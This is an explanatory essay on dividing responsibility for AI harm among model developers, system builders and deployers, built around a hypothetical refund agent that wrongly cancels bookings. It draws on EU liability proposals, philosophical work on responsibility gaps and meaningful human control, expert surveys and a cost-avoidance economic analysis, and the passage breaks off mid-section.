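# The responsibility of AI developers and deployers for the risks they control

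## What does it mean to say that responsibility for AI harm follows control?

Organisations that build or use artificial intelligence (AI) systems may have a responsibility to prevent harm from those systems and to answer for any that occurs. Several firms are usually involved in any one system, so lawmakers, regulators and scholars have had to work out how to divide the responsibility among them. A recurring answer is that responsibility should follow control. Whoever has the power to change a risk should use it to keep the risk down, and a firm that controls only part of a system answers for that part.

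Responsibility for harm was easier to divide before general-purpose models, which one company trains and many others adapt. When a program did one job, such as scoring loan applications, the firm that wrote it often worked closely with the firm that used it, and both could foresee what might go wrong. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) points to the much greater distance between a general-purpose model developer's work and the eventual harm, and to the larger number of specialised roles in between.

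### A refund agent and the three firms behind it

A travel company might use an AI agent to deal with its customers. An agent is a program that uses an AI model to pursue a goal over several steps, with tools that act on other computer systems. This one can look up a booking, cancel it and pay the refund. A software firm built the agent and sells it as a service. An AI laboratory trained the model that reads each message and picks the next step, and the laboratory runs that model on its own servers.

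Arrangements like this are common. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), which surveyed public documentation for 30 prominent agents, found that only the leading AI laboratories and Chinese developers ran their own models. Most of the rest relied on models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Thirteen of the 30 were platforms for automating business tasks, the sort of product a travel company would buy.

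Suppose the laboratory releases a new version of its model, and the software firm switches the agent to it on a Friday. The old version always asked customers to confirm before it cancelled anything, but with the new one the agent treats "could I get a refund?" as an instruction to cancel. By Monday it has cancelled several hundred valid bookings, and some customers find out at the airport.

### Who decides what, and when

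Accounts of an AI system's life usually divide it into stages. A 2022 draft from NIST, the US standards institute, listed seven, from planning to the model's effects in use. For the refund agent, it helps to distinguish nine stages, because permissions, updates and withdrawal each put a different firm in charge.

| Stage | Who decides what | What is hard or impossible to change afterwards |
|---|---|---|
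| Objective and data | The laboratory chooses what the model should be good at and which data it learns from. The travel company chooses to hand refunds to an agent at all. | The laboratory cannot simply delete what the model has learnt. It has to train again or filter the answers. |
| Training | The laboratory chooses which behaviour to reward and which requests the model should refuse. | The other two firms inherit the result. They can steer the model with instructions but cannot rebuild it. |
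| Testing | The laboratory tests the model and the software firm tests the finished agent. The travel company can try it on old bookings. | A fault that all three miss reaches real customers. |
| Release | The laboratory decides whether to release the model, to whom, and whether to host it or publish its weights (the trained parameters). | The laboratory can still restrict a hosted model. It cannot recall published weights. |
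| Integration | The software firm picks a model, writes the agent's standing instructions and connects it to the booking and payment systems. | The software firm can redo all of this, though every change calls for new tests. |
| Permissions | The software firm decides which limits its product offers. The travel company sets them, for instance a ceiling on refunds or staff approval before a cancellation. | A new limit binds future actions only. |
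| Daily use | The travel company decides which customers meet the agent, who watches it and when to step in. | The money has left the account, and the airline may have resold the seat. |
| Updates | The laboratory decides when to replace the model. The software firm decides when to switch, for as long as the laboratory keeps the old version running. | Once the laboratory retires the old version, nobody downstream can go back to it. |
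| Withdrawal | The travel company can stop using the agent, the software firm can end the service, and the laboratory can cut off access to the model. | Withdrawal reverses no cancellation, and nobody can recover events that the logs missed. |

The laboratory makes its choices first, for every business that will use the model, without knowing what those businesses will do. No party in the chain knows everything relevant to the risks. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) sets out what each one knows. The company that trains a model understands its limits and the known ways it fails. The intermediate firms that adapt it are often smaller and less technically able, yet they customise it for the settings where harm occurs. The business that uses it understands its own use best but may be unaware of flaws that others found earlier.

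More testing by the laboratory could close only part of the gap. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that model developers cannot fully anticipate risks that arise only when a model is used with particular tools in a particular setting. They describe an experiment in which Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had an agent run a small office shop. It sold goods below cost and gave steep discounts to staff who asked for them. Months later, with better models and a second agent acting as chief executive, it did much better in Anthropic's own offices. The same system then went to the *Wall Street Journal*, where it lost more than $1,000 and gave away a games console. The trial was small and informal, but only the setting had changed between Anthropic's offices and the newspaper's. Other risks do belong with the developer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the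 example of a model that reproduces sensitive training data, which its developer can prevent more reliably than dozens of downstream firms each adding their own filter.

The travel company has the most power over permissions. Singapore's media and technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), distinguishes an agent's "action-space", meaning what its tools and access rights let it do, from its autonomy, meaning how freely it can choose its own steps. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026) recommends human approval before irreversible actions, such as payments. Dries Buytaert, who founded the web-publishing software Drupal, makes the point for engineers in *Responsibility follows control*, his 2026 essay on dri.es. He notes that a model can write a command to delete a database, but the command runs only if the surrounding system allows it.

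### Developer, deployer, safeguard, control

A *developer* can be either a *model developer* or a *system builder*. The model developer trains an AI model and decides whether and how to release it. The system builder turns the model into a product by adding instructions, data, tools and permissions. The *deployer* is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, on its customers, its staff or the public. In the travel case, the laboratory is the model developer, the software firm is the system builder and the travel company is the deployer.

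Writers do not always use the words this way. Reed and colleagues call the firm in the middle the deployer and the business at the end the user. The EU's main AI law, the AI Act, uses "deployer" much as above but groups developers under "provider". Under the Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a company can be a provider if it has others develop a system and puts it into service under its own name. The travel company could therefore count as the provider if it commissioned the agent and ran it under its own brand, even if it wrote none of the code, so legal labels match control only roughly.

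The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. A *safeguard* is any technical, contractual or organisational measure that lowers either. A confirmation step makes a wrong cancellation less likely. A limit of twenty cancellations a day would not have prevented the first mistake, but it would have greatly reduced that weekend's damage. A contract clause requiring the software firm to test each new model version before switching to it is also a safeguard.

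*Control* is the combination of the power to change a risk, access to the knowledge needed, and the authority to act. On the weekend of the cancellations, the laboratory could have stopped serving the new version within minutes, but it saw only a stream of text from thousands of businesses and couldn't tell which replies ended in a cancelled flight. On Saturday afternoon, a supervisor at the travel company noticed the pattern in the booking records and understood what was happening, but she had no authority to switch the agent off, and the one manager who did was away. A product's design can also limit control. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* found no documented way to stop four of its 30 agents, and on some business platforms the only choice was to halt every agent at once or withdraw the whole deployment.

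The software firm controlled the switch of model. It decided to make the switch, knew that the agent could cancel bookings, and could have tested the new version on old conversations first. The travel company controlled the agent's permissions. It knew better than anyone that a cancelled seat is hard to get back, and it could have required a member of staff to approve each cancellation. It also decided who could stop the agent, so it is responsible for the supervisor's lack of authority. The laboratory's share of responsibility is narrower. It depends on whether the laboratory knew, or could have found out, that the new version was quicker to act without confirmation, and whether it told its customers.

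The definition refers to "access" because firms would benefit from not knowing about risks if they had control only over the ones they knew about. Reed and colleagues see this incentive already in regulation, where a firm that monitors little can plead ignorance, while one that monitors carefully collects evidence against itself and acquires a duty to step in. A travel company that never opens its agent's logs still has control in the sense used here, because it could have read them.

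A deployer may lack access for reasons it can't control, though. Of the 30 agents in the *Index*, 25 had no published results from internal safety tests, and 23 had no published information about testing by outsiders. The survey covered only public documents, and a paying customer may learn more under contract. But if a deployer asks for information and the developer withholds it, some of the responsibility should shift to the developer. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded in *Ensure Accountability Across the AI Lifecycle and Value Chain* (2024) that developers should tell deployers about intended uses, and that deployers should report back on how they have changed a system and what effects it has had.

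A more basic objection is that nobody controlled the cancellations, because the agent chose them. Reed and colleagues take this seriously. The person using an agent sets the goal while the agent works out the means, so its actions can surprise everyone involved, and they doubt that rules resting on human foresight will keep working. They also report that the Dutch tax authority, whose automated scoring system had marked thousands of benefit applicants from certain minorities as suspected of fraud, argued that no human had decided to discriminate. The Dutch data protection authority rejected this, holding that an organisation that deploys a decision-making system and uses its output takes on responsibility for it. That seems right for the travel company as well, because somebody there chose to let a program cancel bookings without asking, even if nobody chose to cancel any particular one.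 An agent's autonomy weakens people's control over its individual actions, but they still control the conditions under which it acts, at least while they can limit its tools and shut it down.

### Preventing harm and answering for it

The duty to prevent harm applies before anything has gone wrong. If the travel company ought to require approval for cancellations, it is in breach from the first day it fails to, even if a year passes without a bad one. Blame and liability concern harm that has already occurred. Blame is a judgement on somebody's conduct, while liability is a legal obligation, usually to pay compensation. A careless firm that happens to cause no harm has therefore failed in its duty but owes nobody damages. Liability can also exist without blame. Under *strict liability*, a party must pay for harm without anyone having to prove that it was careless, so even a careful firm may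 have to pay.

Buytaert thinks it is easier to decide who should be held responsible after harm than to decide what governments should require in advance. His model is road traffic. Carmakers certify that their vehicles meet safety standards, drivers pass a test, and bars need a licence they can lose, so each rule falls on whoever controls a particular decision. Commenters to NTIA disagreed about whether regulation should focus on developers or deployers. The Center for Data Innovation, a think tank, urged regulators to concentrate on the organisations that put algorithms to use, because they make the most important decisions about the algorithms' effects. Others favoured developers, who hold privileged knowledge and may be best placed to manage certain risks. NTIA held that both should be accountable, which fits the travel case, where either the software firm or the travel company could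 have prevented the cancellations on its own.

Liability also gives a firm that expects to pay for harm a reason to avoid it. The European Parliament's *Civil liability regime for artificial intelligence* (2020), a resolution asking the European Commission to propose a law, describes compensating victims and discouraging harm as liability's double role. But liability cannot replace the duty to prevent harm, because compensation three months later does not put a family on the flight they missed.

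Control determines who must act to prevent harm and helps determine who pays when harm occurs. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) proposes treating an AI system as a stack of layers, recording which participant holds each one, and allocating liability for a failed layer to whoever controls it. Being recorded as the owner of a deployed chatbot would not, by itself, make a travel company responsible for layers it cannot control, such as the laboratory's training of the model.

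### The Expert Group's finding of 2019

*Liability for Artificial Intelligence and Other Emerging Digital Technologies* (2019), by the European Commission's independent Expert Group on Liability and New Technologies, contains an early official statement of the principle. Finding 10 places strict liability on the *operator*, the person who controls the risk connected with operating the technology and who benefits from the operation.

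The experts argued at length about self-driving cars before settling on the word "operator". Some pointed out that once most accidents come from faulty technology, the producer has the main control over the risk and can avoid accidents most cheaply. But the owner still decides when, where and why to use the car, and benefits directly. Owners would also pay for the producer's insurance anyway, through the price of the car. The group chose "operator" because it applies to whoever has control, and it treated control as a matter of degree, from merely switching a machine on to determining what it does. The experts noted that the more autonomous the system is, the less anyone controls the details, and the more it may matter who keeps updating the algorithms.

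That allows two operators at once. In the travel case, the company would be the *frontend operator*, which mainly decides on and benefits from the agent's use, and the software firm would be a *backend operator*, which continuously defines the agent's features and supports it. The laboratory might be another, since it hosts and changes the model. Finding 11 puts strict liability on whichever operator has more control over the risks. Benefit helps identify operators, but the experts thought it too hard to measure to decide which of two operators should be liable.

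The European Parliament took up the idea in October 2020, by 626 votes to 25 with 40 abstentions. Its resolution justifies holding operators liable on the grounds that they control a risk, as car owners do. It defines exercising control broadly, as any action that influences the system's operation and therefore how much outsiders are exposed to its risks. The definition does not require knowledge, so the laboratory's new model version would by itself count as an exercise of control.

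Neither text was law. The Expert Group also wanted strict liability, for the time being, mainly for machines that move through public spaces, such as vehicles, drones and delivery robots, rather than for cases like the refund agent. It noted that strict liability typically covers physical harm to people or property but not purely financial loss, which is most of what the travel company's customers suffered. For less dangerous technology, the experts proposed ordinary duties of care: operators should choose a suitable system, monitor it and maintain it, and producers should design their products to make this possible. Under these rules, the customers could rely on their contract with the travel company or show that it had been careless in one of those respects. Letting an agent cancel bookings all weekend, with nobody on duty who could stop it, would be strong evidence of carelessness.

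## Why should those who control a risk, or profit from it, be the ones responsible?

In the Expert Group's report, the operator both controls a risk and benefits from it. Control and benefit are separate reasons for holding someone responsible, and they can apply to different people.

### Control and knowledge

Most accounts of moral responsibility require control and knowledge. In *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023) hold people responsible for an event if they helped to cause it, could in practice have chosen not to, and could reasonably have foreseen what would follow. Blame also requires that they fell short of a duty or of the care that others can expect. If a driver's brakes fail without warning and she crashes, she has caused the crash but is not responsible for it, because she could not have stopped the car and had no reason to expect the failure.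 If a mechanic had told her a week earlier that the brakes were worn, she would have had both the chance and the reason to stay off the road.

Control matters because blaming people implies that they should have acted differently, which is unfair if they could not have. This reasoning is even stronger for duties to prevent harm, since a duty can guide only someone able to carry it out. The travel company could have required staff approval before its agent cancelled a booking, while its customers could not. The company also chose to expose them to the agent's mistakes without giving them a say.

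Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, state the usual view that people can be to blame for what they should have known as well as for what they knew.

### Matthias's responsibility gap

Ordinary machines fit these conditions well. Matthias (2004) explained in *The responsibility gap* that a machine's operating manual transfers control from the manufacturer to the operator by describing what the machine will do in normal use. The operator can then predict the machine's behavior and decide how to use it. Matthias applied this even to candles, whose instructions everybody knows without reading them. Someone who burns down his house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is.

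Matthias thought that learning machines upset this arrangement. He imagined an office lift that keeps adjusting itself to the building's traffic and one day leaves an executive stuck on the 34th floor for half an hour, so that he misses a meeting at considerable cost. Nobody gave the lift a wrong command, and the manufacturer could not have predicted what it would do after it changed its own settings. Matthias argued that people cannot inspect what a neural network has learnt or failed to learn, and can only test it and watch the output. He also argued that a system that learns by trial and error while in use is bound to make errors, so a mistake no longer shows that somebody built it badly.

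Andreas Matthias concluded that "nobody has enough control" over a growing class of machine actions to take responsibility for them. This is the *responsibility gap*. He thought it unrealistic to give up such machines. He noted that when an accident is nobody's fault, society bears the cost collectively, for instance through taxes and insurance.

Only part of the argument carries over to the refund agent. Its model changed over the weekend because people chose to release a new version and switch to it, not because it changed itself. The point about inspection does carry over, because nobody could have learned from reading the model's parameters that it would treat a question as an instruction, though testing would probably have revealed this. In a footnote to the lift example, Matthias allows that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of the dangers.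 He calls this "a different point", but his critics start from a similar one.

### Tracing harm back to an earlier choice

A drunk driver may be unable to brake in time, but we still blame him because he could have chosen not to drive. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call this indirect blame. They add that the person to blame need not be the one who did the harm, since someone who sabotages a car may be responsible when another person crashes it. For machines, they apply this idea to "enablers" such as designers, engineers, manufacturers and regulators. If a self-driving car injures someone because its engineers were negligent, the engineers are to blame even though none of them was driving.

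Responsibility is harder to assign when everyone has been careful. In *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems*, Porter (2021) imagines a care home whose lifting robots adapt to each resident. Specialists in ageing and physical therapy helped develop them. One day a resident expresses his preferences in an unusual way while a lawnmower is running outside, and for no discernible reason the robot pulls too hard and wrenches his shoulders and wrists.

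Porter argues that using such a machine is a form of delegation, and that those who delegate a task remain responsible for the outcome even though they no longer control or foresee each action. Here, the people responsible are those who put the robot to work in the home and those who designed it, set its limits and approved it. They also deserve blame if they were negligent or if the purpose of using the robot did not justify the risk. Sparing staff exhausting work while helping residents to stand might well justify a small risk.

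Porter accepts that she is making an exception to the control and knowledge conditions, and a critic could ask why delegation justifies one. The best reply is that the delegators controlled whether to take the risk at all, and knew that an adaptive machine might go wrong in ways they could not list. That seems enough to make them responsible for the decision, though it is less clear that they are responsible for every consequence.

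### Meaningful human control

Tracing works only if there is a suitable person to trace the harm back to, and this can be made a design requirement. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) is mainly about weapons. Campaigners and governments wanted humans to keep "meaningful" control over the use of force, but lacked a detailed account of what that meant. Having a person "in the loop" is not enough, because that person may lack the information or the options to change anything. For example, an operator who presses a button by reflex whenever a light comes on is in the loop but has very little control.

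Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for meaningful human control. Under *tracking*, a system must respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and deploy it, and to the relevant facts around it. Under *tracing*, every outcome must be traceable to at least one person in the chain of design and operation who has a proper moral understanding of what the system does, not just formal responsibility for it.

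The refund agent fails the tracking condition because it did not respond to the travel company's good reason not to cancel the flight of someone who was only asking a question. Whether the tracing condition is met depends on whether anyone at the software firm understood how the new version behaved before switching to it. If nobody had tried it on old conversations, probably nobody understood it.

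Tracking differs from control in the ordinary sense. *Realising Meaningful Human Control Over Automated Driving Systems* explains that engineers usually think of control as a causal relation between an operator and a machine, whereas tracking concerns how well the machine's behaviour fits its controllers' reasons. A company could therefore fail this condition even if it could shut an agent down at any moment. Someone also has to decide whose reasons count, as *Many roads lead to Rome*, an interview study of doctors' attitudes to decision-support software, points out. A customer wants a quick refund, but the travel company may prefer a slow one. The two conditions are more useful to engineers deciding what to build than to a court deciding which of two firms is responsible.

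### Kiener's abundance of responsibility

Maximilian Kiener thinks the trouble with AI is too much responsibility. His *AI and Responsibility* (2024) starts from an example by the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver runs over a child through no fault of his own. Nobody should blame the driver, but it would be callous of him to dismiss the death as bad luck. The parents can reasonably ask him what happened and whether he took care, and he ought to answer. Kiener explains that a duty we fail to fulfil turns into a duty to do the next best thing, which here means answering the parents.

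He calls this *strict moral answerability*. A person is answerable for a harm, even without being at fault, if she caused or contributed to it and had a duty to guard against that kind of harm. In one of his cases, a self-driving car speeds up because its software misclassifies a brief gap in the fog as a clear road. The owner has fitted fuel-efficient tyres with less grip, and the car skids and crashes. Neither the software nor the tyres would have caused the crash alone, so both the engineer and the owner must answer for it. Having more people involved does not excuse anyone, although a smaller contribution may make the duty to answer less pressing. Testers, interface designers, safety consultants and executives may also be answerable.

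Victims cannot make everybody answer, and it would be arbitrary and unjust to pick out a few. Kiener suggests that people could get around this by voluntarily taking responsibility, which gives others permission to single them out. For example, a travel company could promise customers in advance that it will answer for whatever its agent does.

Kiener may have shown less than his title suggests. Matthias was worried about liability as well as explanation, and a passenger who has missed her flight will want her money back. Kiener replies that a fair system of answering to one another might leave little need for blame, unless the answers reveal fault. That is plausible for the engineer in the fog, but less reassuring if a company can meet its obligation with a well-written letter.

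### Control gaps and the duty of moral control

Veluwenkamp and Hindriks call the idea of a responsibility gap incoherent. Such a gap is supposed to arise when blame is fitting but there is nobody we can blame. They argue that if blame is fitting, we have a reason to blame someone, and we can only have a reason to do what is possible. So if there is truly nobody to blame, blame was never fitting and the event was an accident. They suspect that more often we have overlooked someone earlier in the chain of events.

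The argument depends on defining "fitting" so that it always comes with a reason to act. Someone who thinks a victim's resentment can be fitting even without a proper target will reject that premise. But Veluwenkamp and Hindriks's alternative proposal does not need the argument to succeed. They say the real problem is a *control gap*, where an agent's actual control over what it does falls short of the moral control it ought to have. Moral control is the ability to recognise moral reasons and act on them. A machine without this ability should at least behave as if it had it, well enough to keep the risk to others acceptable. They allow that the standard may be higher for machines than for people.

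The duty to close the gap falls on the enablers when the machine is not a moral agent. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks describe four ways to do this. One is to turn the machine into a moral agent, which is not an option for today's systems. The others are to give its operators meaningful control, build in safety barriers, and restrict where and how people may use it. For the refund agent, staff approval would be a form of human control, a daily limit on cancellations would be a barrier, and a ban on agents handling bookings within two days of departure would be a restriction on use.

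This view is attractive because, like any duty to prevent harm, it applies before anything has gone wrong. Matthias asked whom we can blame once a machine has done something unpredictable. A more useful question for a company deciding whether to deploy an agent is whether it has enough control over an unpredictable machine to use it.

### The argument from benefit

The argument from benefit is that whoever profits from a risky activity should also bear its losses. Suppose all three firms behind the refund agent had tested it, warned each other and kept watch, and a few customers still lost their flights. Matthias would leave the cost with society, because nobody was careless. But the travel company uses the agent because it costs less than staff, and if it keeps the savings while passengers pay for the mistakes, the passengers are subsidising the company.

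In public debate, people often express this idea as a complaint about large technology firms. Karen Yeung warned in a 2019 Council of Europe study, quoted by Veluwenkamp and Hindriks, that such firms could reap the benefits of AI-driven platforms "without the concomitant burdens".

However, benefits are hard to determine, as the Expert Group recognised. Passengers also gain if they can get a refund at midnight or pay lower fares. The fairness argument also weakens as losses grow. If a company saves €10,000 with its agent and the agent does €1 million of damage, the company hasn't profited at its customers' expense overall, and the case for making it pay the full million needs another basis, such as its decision to run the risk. Most importantly, someone can profit from a system without being able to make it safer, so benefit is a poor guide to who should prevent harm.

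### An investor and a volunteer

Usually the same firms have both the control and the profits. Two cases separate them.

A teacher owns a tiny stake in the AI laboratory through her pension fund. She receives a share of the profits but sees no test results and cannot delay a release. Because she has no control, she has no duty to prevent harm and deserves no blame. Kiener's conditions give the same result, even if her money counts as a small contribution to the harm, because nothing in her position obliges her to guard against cancelled flights. On the argument from benefit, though, she should bear some of the loss. The simplest way is for the laboratory to compensate victims before it pays its shareholders, so that her stake is worth a little less. An investor who uses a board seat to press for an early release is in a different position, because she is exercising control.

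Suppose a programmer trains a model in his spare time and publishes its weights for free, and a fraudster uses it to write convincing letters to pensioners. The programmer earned nothing, so the argument from benefit does not apply to him. But he alone decided whether to publish, and he could have checked first what the model would write. If the model contributed to the fraud, and publishing such a model carries a duty to guard against that sort of misuse, Kiener's conditions make him answerable to the victims. He had to meet that duty before publication, since he cannot recall the weights. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks would presumably count him as an enabler. If he took sensible precautions, he may owe only an explanation, but publishing the model for free does not excuse taking none.

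Control therefore seems the better basis for duties to prevent harm and for blame when somebody neglects them. Benefit is more useful for deciding who should pay when people cause a loss despite taking care. Both judgments can also depend on who could prevent the harm most cheaply.

### Avoiding control on purpose

If responsibility follows control, a firm may benefit from having less control. It could buy an agent that it cannot inspect, keep few records and assign nobody to read them. Reed and colleagues identified this incentive in regulation, and the philosopher Philip Pettit has raised a similar worry about loopholes that let individuals escape blame. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks answer that people who arrange for a machine to do wrong for them are indirectly to blame because they arranged it.

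Firms that scheme to avoid responsibility are probably less common than firms that never look for risks because looking costs money. People are responsible for what they should have known, and a firm that sets an agent to work without the means to supervise it has already failed in its duty of moral control. Its ignorance on the day of the accident is no better an excuse than a drunk driver's slow reactions. The firm may benefit in practice, however, because a victim cannot easily prove what it should have known if it kept no records. The principle still holds, but this is a good reason to require records.

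People should not be held responsible just because they were nearest to a failure. Porter, Ryan and colleagues discuss the "moral crumple zone", in which a frontline worker can absorb the blame for a whole system's failure, much as part of a car absorbs the force of a crash. In 2018 an Uber test vehicle killed Elaine Herzberg in Arizona. The safety driver had been negligent, but she alone was held criminally liable, despite well-documented engineering failures. A company can create a crumple zone by giving a junior employee formal authority over a system without the time or information to use it. That authority alone doesn't give the employee control, so most of the responsibility stays with the people who set up the job.

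Matthias told The Irish Times that closing the gap means tackling powerful companies like Google and Apple.

### What the public and experts think

People may not comply with rules on responsibility that seem arbitrary to them, so it helps to know what they find intuitive. Two recent studies asked members of the public and AI experts who they think is responsible. The studies measured only opinions, and most people could be wrong about who is responsible.

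*In the loop, out of sync*, a short conference abstract, reports two online experiments with 780 participants in total. All participants read about an AI system that sorts hospital patients by urgency and misclassifies one of them, who dies a preventable death. They then rated the responsibility of the AI system, the nurse operating it, the hospital IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

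In the first experiment, with 260 people, the researchers varied whether the nurse had to approve each of the system's decisions, could step in when necessary, or had no part in them. Ratings differed little between the first two roles, although regulators and scholars put a lot of weight on the distinction between approving decisions and overseeing them. When the system ran by itself, ratings of the nurse, the IT staff and the board all changed significantly, and the nurse's changed most.

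The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied whether the system met Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's two conditions. When it did not, blame shifted towards the IT staff and the board. The researchers call this effect pronounced, but it accounted for only about 2% of the variation in ratings of the IT staff and 3% for the board. Ratings of the nurse did not change significantly, so participants saw the fault in the design but still blamed the nurse, which is how a moral crumple zone forms. One fictional hospital scenario is weak evidence for how people would judge a bank or a travel company, though the researchers say they have tested further scenarios.

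*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports that the experts it surveyed held AI developers and governments more responsible for addressing AI risks than the people affected by them. The survey was a Delphi study, which has several rounds so that participants can see one another's anonymous answers and revise their own. From September to November 2025, 272 specialists from 37 countries rated how responsible seven kinds of actor were for addressing each of 24 risks, on a scale from 1 to 5. Developers of general-purpose models received a median of 4 to 5 on nearly every risk, as did governments, regulators and standards bodies. Members of the public affected by AI mostly received 2 or 3, although the experts considered them, along with users, the most vulnerable. One expert wrote that affected people "lack both the agency and systemic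 leverage to mitigate risk".

The survey by Saeri and colleagues gives only limited support for basing responsibility on control, because the link was partly built into its questions. It defined responsibility as a combination of obligation, capability and causal influence, and asked for one rating covering all three. An expert who thought that developers had the most power but no special obligation could still have given them a high score. Between 34 and 163 people rated each risk, all in areas where they claimed expertise, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Saeri and colleagues describe the remaining disagreement about responsibility as largely normative. For example, they do not expect more data to settle whether a company that only supplies computing power should answer for what others do with it.

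## Which party can prevent harm at the lowest cost?

Either the software firm or the travel company could have prevented the wrong cancellations, so control alone does not determine which of them should have. The software firm could have spent an afternoon testing the new model on old conversations, which would have protected every travel company using its agent. Having staff approve cancellations, by contrast, would have cost the travel company wages every day. Economists who study accident law look for rules that lead firms to take precautions that are worth their cost.

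### The cheapest cost avoider

The legal scholar Guido Calabresi argued in 1970 that accident law should be just and should also keep the total cost of accidents low. That total includes the harm itself, precautions against it, and the expense of insurance and settling claims. According to Schäfer and Schönenberger's (1998) encyclopedia entry on liability rules, he concluded that if any one of several parties could have prevented an accident, the one who could have done so most cheaply should pay for it. This party, called the *cheapest cost avoider*, may be the injurer, the victim or somebody else.

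The idea builds on work by the economist Ronald Coase, who argued in 1960 that if bargaining cost nothing, people would agree on the cheapest precaution regardless of the law. Strangers cannot negotiate before an accident, so Calabresi wanted courts to assign the cost to whoever would have borne it under such an agreement.

A court rarely knows what each precaution would have cost. The American judge Learned Hand proposed in 1947 that a person is careless if they fail to take a precaution whose burden is less than the probability of the accident multiplied by the size of the loss, so a judge needs all three numbers to apply his test. Hirschoff and Calabresi (1972), in *Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts*, suggested that the court should only decide which party was better placed to compare the cost of accidents with the cost of avoiding them, and to act on the comparison. That party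 pays for the accidents and can work out which precautions are worthwhile. This approach is appealing for AI because a judge is badly placed to estimate what another month of testing would have achieved. It is less helpful when the laboratory understands the model and the deployer understands the setting, since neither can do the whole calculation alone.

### Care and level of activity

*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell 1980) distinguishes how carefully people do something from how much of it they do. Its main example is driving. Under a negligence rule, only careless injurers pay, so a driver who takes proper care owes nothing to a pedestrian he hits. The rule gives him a reason to drive carefully but not to drive less, even though each extra mile puts pedestrians at some risk. Under strict liability, he pays for every accident he causes, so he has to count that risk as a cost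 of the trip. With taxis, fares rise to cover the expected accidents, and people take fewer rides.

When a company uses an AI agent, care includes testing, spending limits and staff approval, while its level of activity is how much work it gives the agent. A court can fairly easily find that nobody was on duty to stop an agent, but it would struggle to say that the company should have given the agent half as many bookings. Strict liability leaves that decision to the company and makes it pay for the resulting harm.

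Liability can also discourage useful activity. *AI Model Design and Physician Liability*, a theoretical paper from 2026, considers a doctor whose AI tool works less well for one group of patients, and who is liable if relying on it leads to the wrong treatment for someone in that group. She may stop using the tool for those patients, even in cases where it would have helped them. Liability is best at setting the right level of activity when the party that pays for the harm also receives most of the benefit, but here most of the benefit goes to patients.

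### An invented example

Calabresi's rule suits accidents that one party could have prevented alone. Developers often reduce a risk by improving the model while deployers reduce the same risk by adding checks around it, and neither can remove it.

In an invented example, a developer supplies an agent to 1,000 deployers, each of which has a 1% chance per year of an accident that costs its customers $1 million. The developer can halve this chance for every deployer with a safeguard that costs $400,000 a year in total. Each deployer can cut its own chance by 80% with a safeguard that costs $2,000 a year. With both safeguards, the chance falls to 0.1%.

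| Who takes care | Chance of an accident per deployer | Cost of safeguards | Expected harm | Total yearly cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1% | $0 | $10m | $10m |
| Developer only | 0.5% | $0.4m | $5m | $5.4m |
| Deployers only | 0.2% | $2m | $2m | $4.0m |
| Both | 0.1% | $2.4m | $1m | $3.4m |

The cheapest cost avoider is hard to identify here. On its own, the developer's safeguard costs 8 cents per dollar of harm prevented, compared with 25 cents for the deployers'. But the deployers' safeguard prevents more harm, so if only one side could act, it should be the deployers. The best result requires both safeguards, so a rule that holds only one party responsible would not achieve it.

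The answer also depends on the number of deployers. If they take care, the developer's safeguard saves only $1,000 of expected harm per deployer, so it is worth its $400,000 cost only if there are more than 400 deployers. If they took no care, it would save $5,000 per deployer and be worthwhile with more than 80. A developer with 200 customers could therefore be right to leave the safeguard out, but only if those customers are careful. A developer that publishes open weights may not know how many deployers it has or how careful they are.

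### What each liability rule would produce

Suppose that only deployers are liable and must pay for all of their customers' losses. Each will spend $2,000 to avoid $8,000 of expected payments. The developer pays for no accidents, so it has no reason to spend $400,000. The total is $4.0m, $600,000 more than necessary.

If the developer alone is liable, it will spend $400,000 to save $5m. The deployers no longer lose money when their customers are harmed, so they drop their own safeguard, and the total rises to $5.4m.

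Schäfer and Schönenberger point out that when every loss is shared in fixed proportions, each side saves only a fraction of the harm it prevents, so it takes too little care. In this example, both sides act only if the developer's share is between 40% and 50%, and a legislature would need luck to choose a share in that range. Below that range, the developer's share of the $1m saving is less than its $400,000 cost. Above it, a deployer's share of its $4,000 saving is less than its $2,000 cost.

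Making each side liable for its own lack of care works better. If a court treats a missing safeguard as carelessness, the developer can spend $400,000 or face at least $1m in payments, and each deployer can spend $2,000 or face at least $4,000. Both then take care, and the total cost is $3.4m. Schäfer and Schönenberger show that negligence rules generally lead both sides to take care in two-sided accidents, as long as courts set the standard of care correctly. Colorado has adopted a similar rule for discrimination claims about important decisions that automated systems influence. According to *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026), the state's 2026 law divides liability between developers and deployers by their relative fault.

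A negligence rule has two drawbacks in the example. Customers still lose $1m a year, and nobody compensates them because everybody was careful. Some deployers will also use the agent when they should not. For example, a small company might gain $2,500 a year from the agent before paying $2,000 for the safeguard. The company is $500 better off, but its customers face $1,000 of expected harm, so it would be better overall if the company did not use the agent.

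A mixed rule can deal with both problems. Deployers would pay for every loss but could recover the money from a developer that had left out its safeguard. Both sides would still take care, customers would be compensated, and the small company would give up the agent because it would now pay the $1,000 itself. Courts would still have to judge whether the developer had been careful. Shavell proved that no liability rule can give both parties to an accident between strangers the right level of activity, because each would have to bear the whole loss. But a developer and its deployers are not strangers, and if liability makes the agent less valuable to deployers, the developer will sell fewer agents.

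### Why contracts may not fix the result

If only deployers are liable, they could in principle pay the developer to add the missing safeguard. The safeguard would save them $1m a year in total. If each deployer paid an extra $500, the developer would cover its costs and have $100,000 left over, and each deployer would still be $500 better off.

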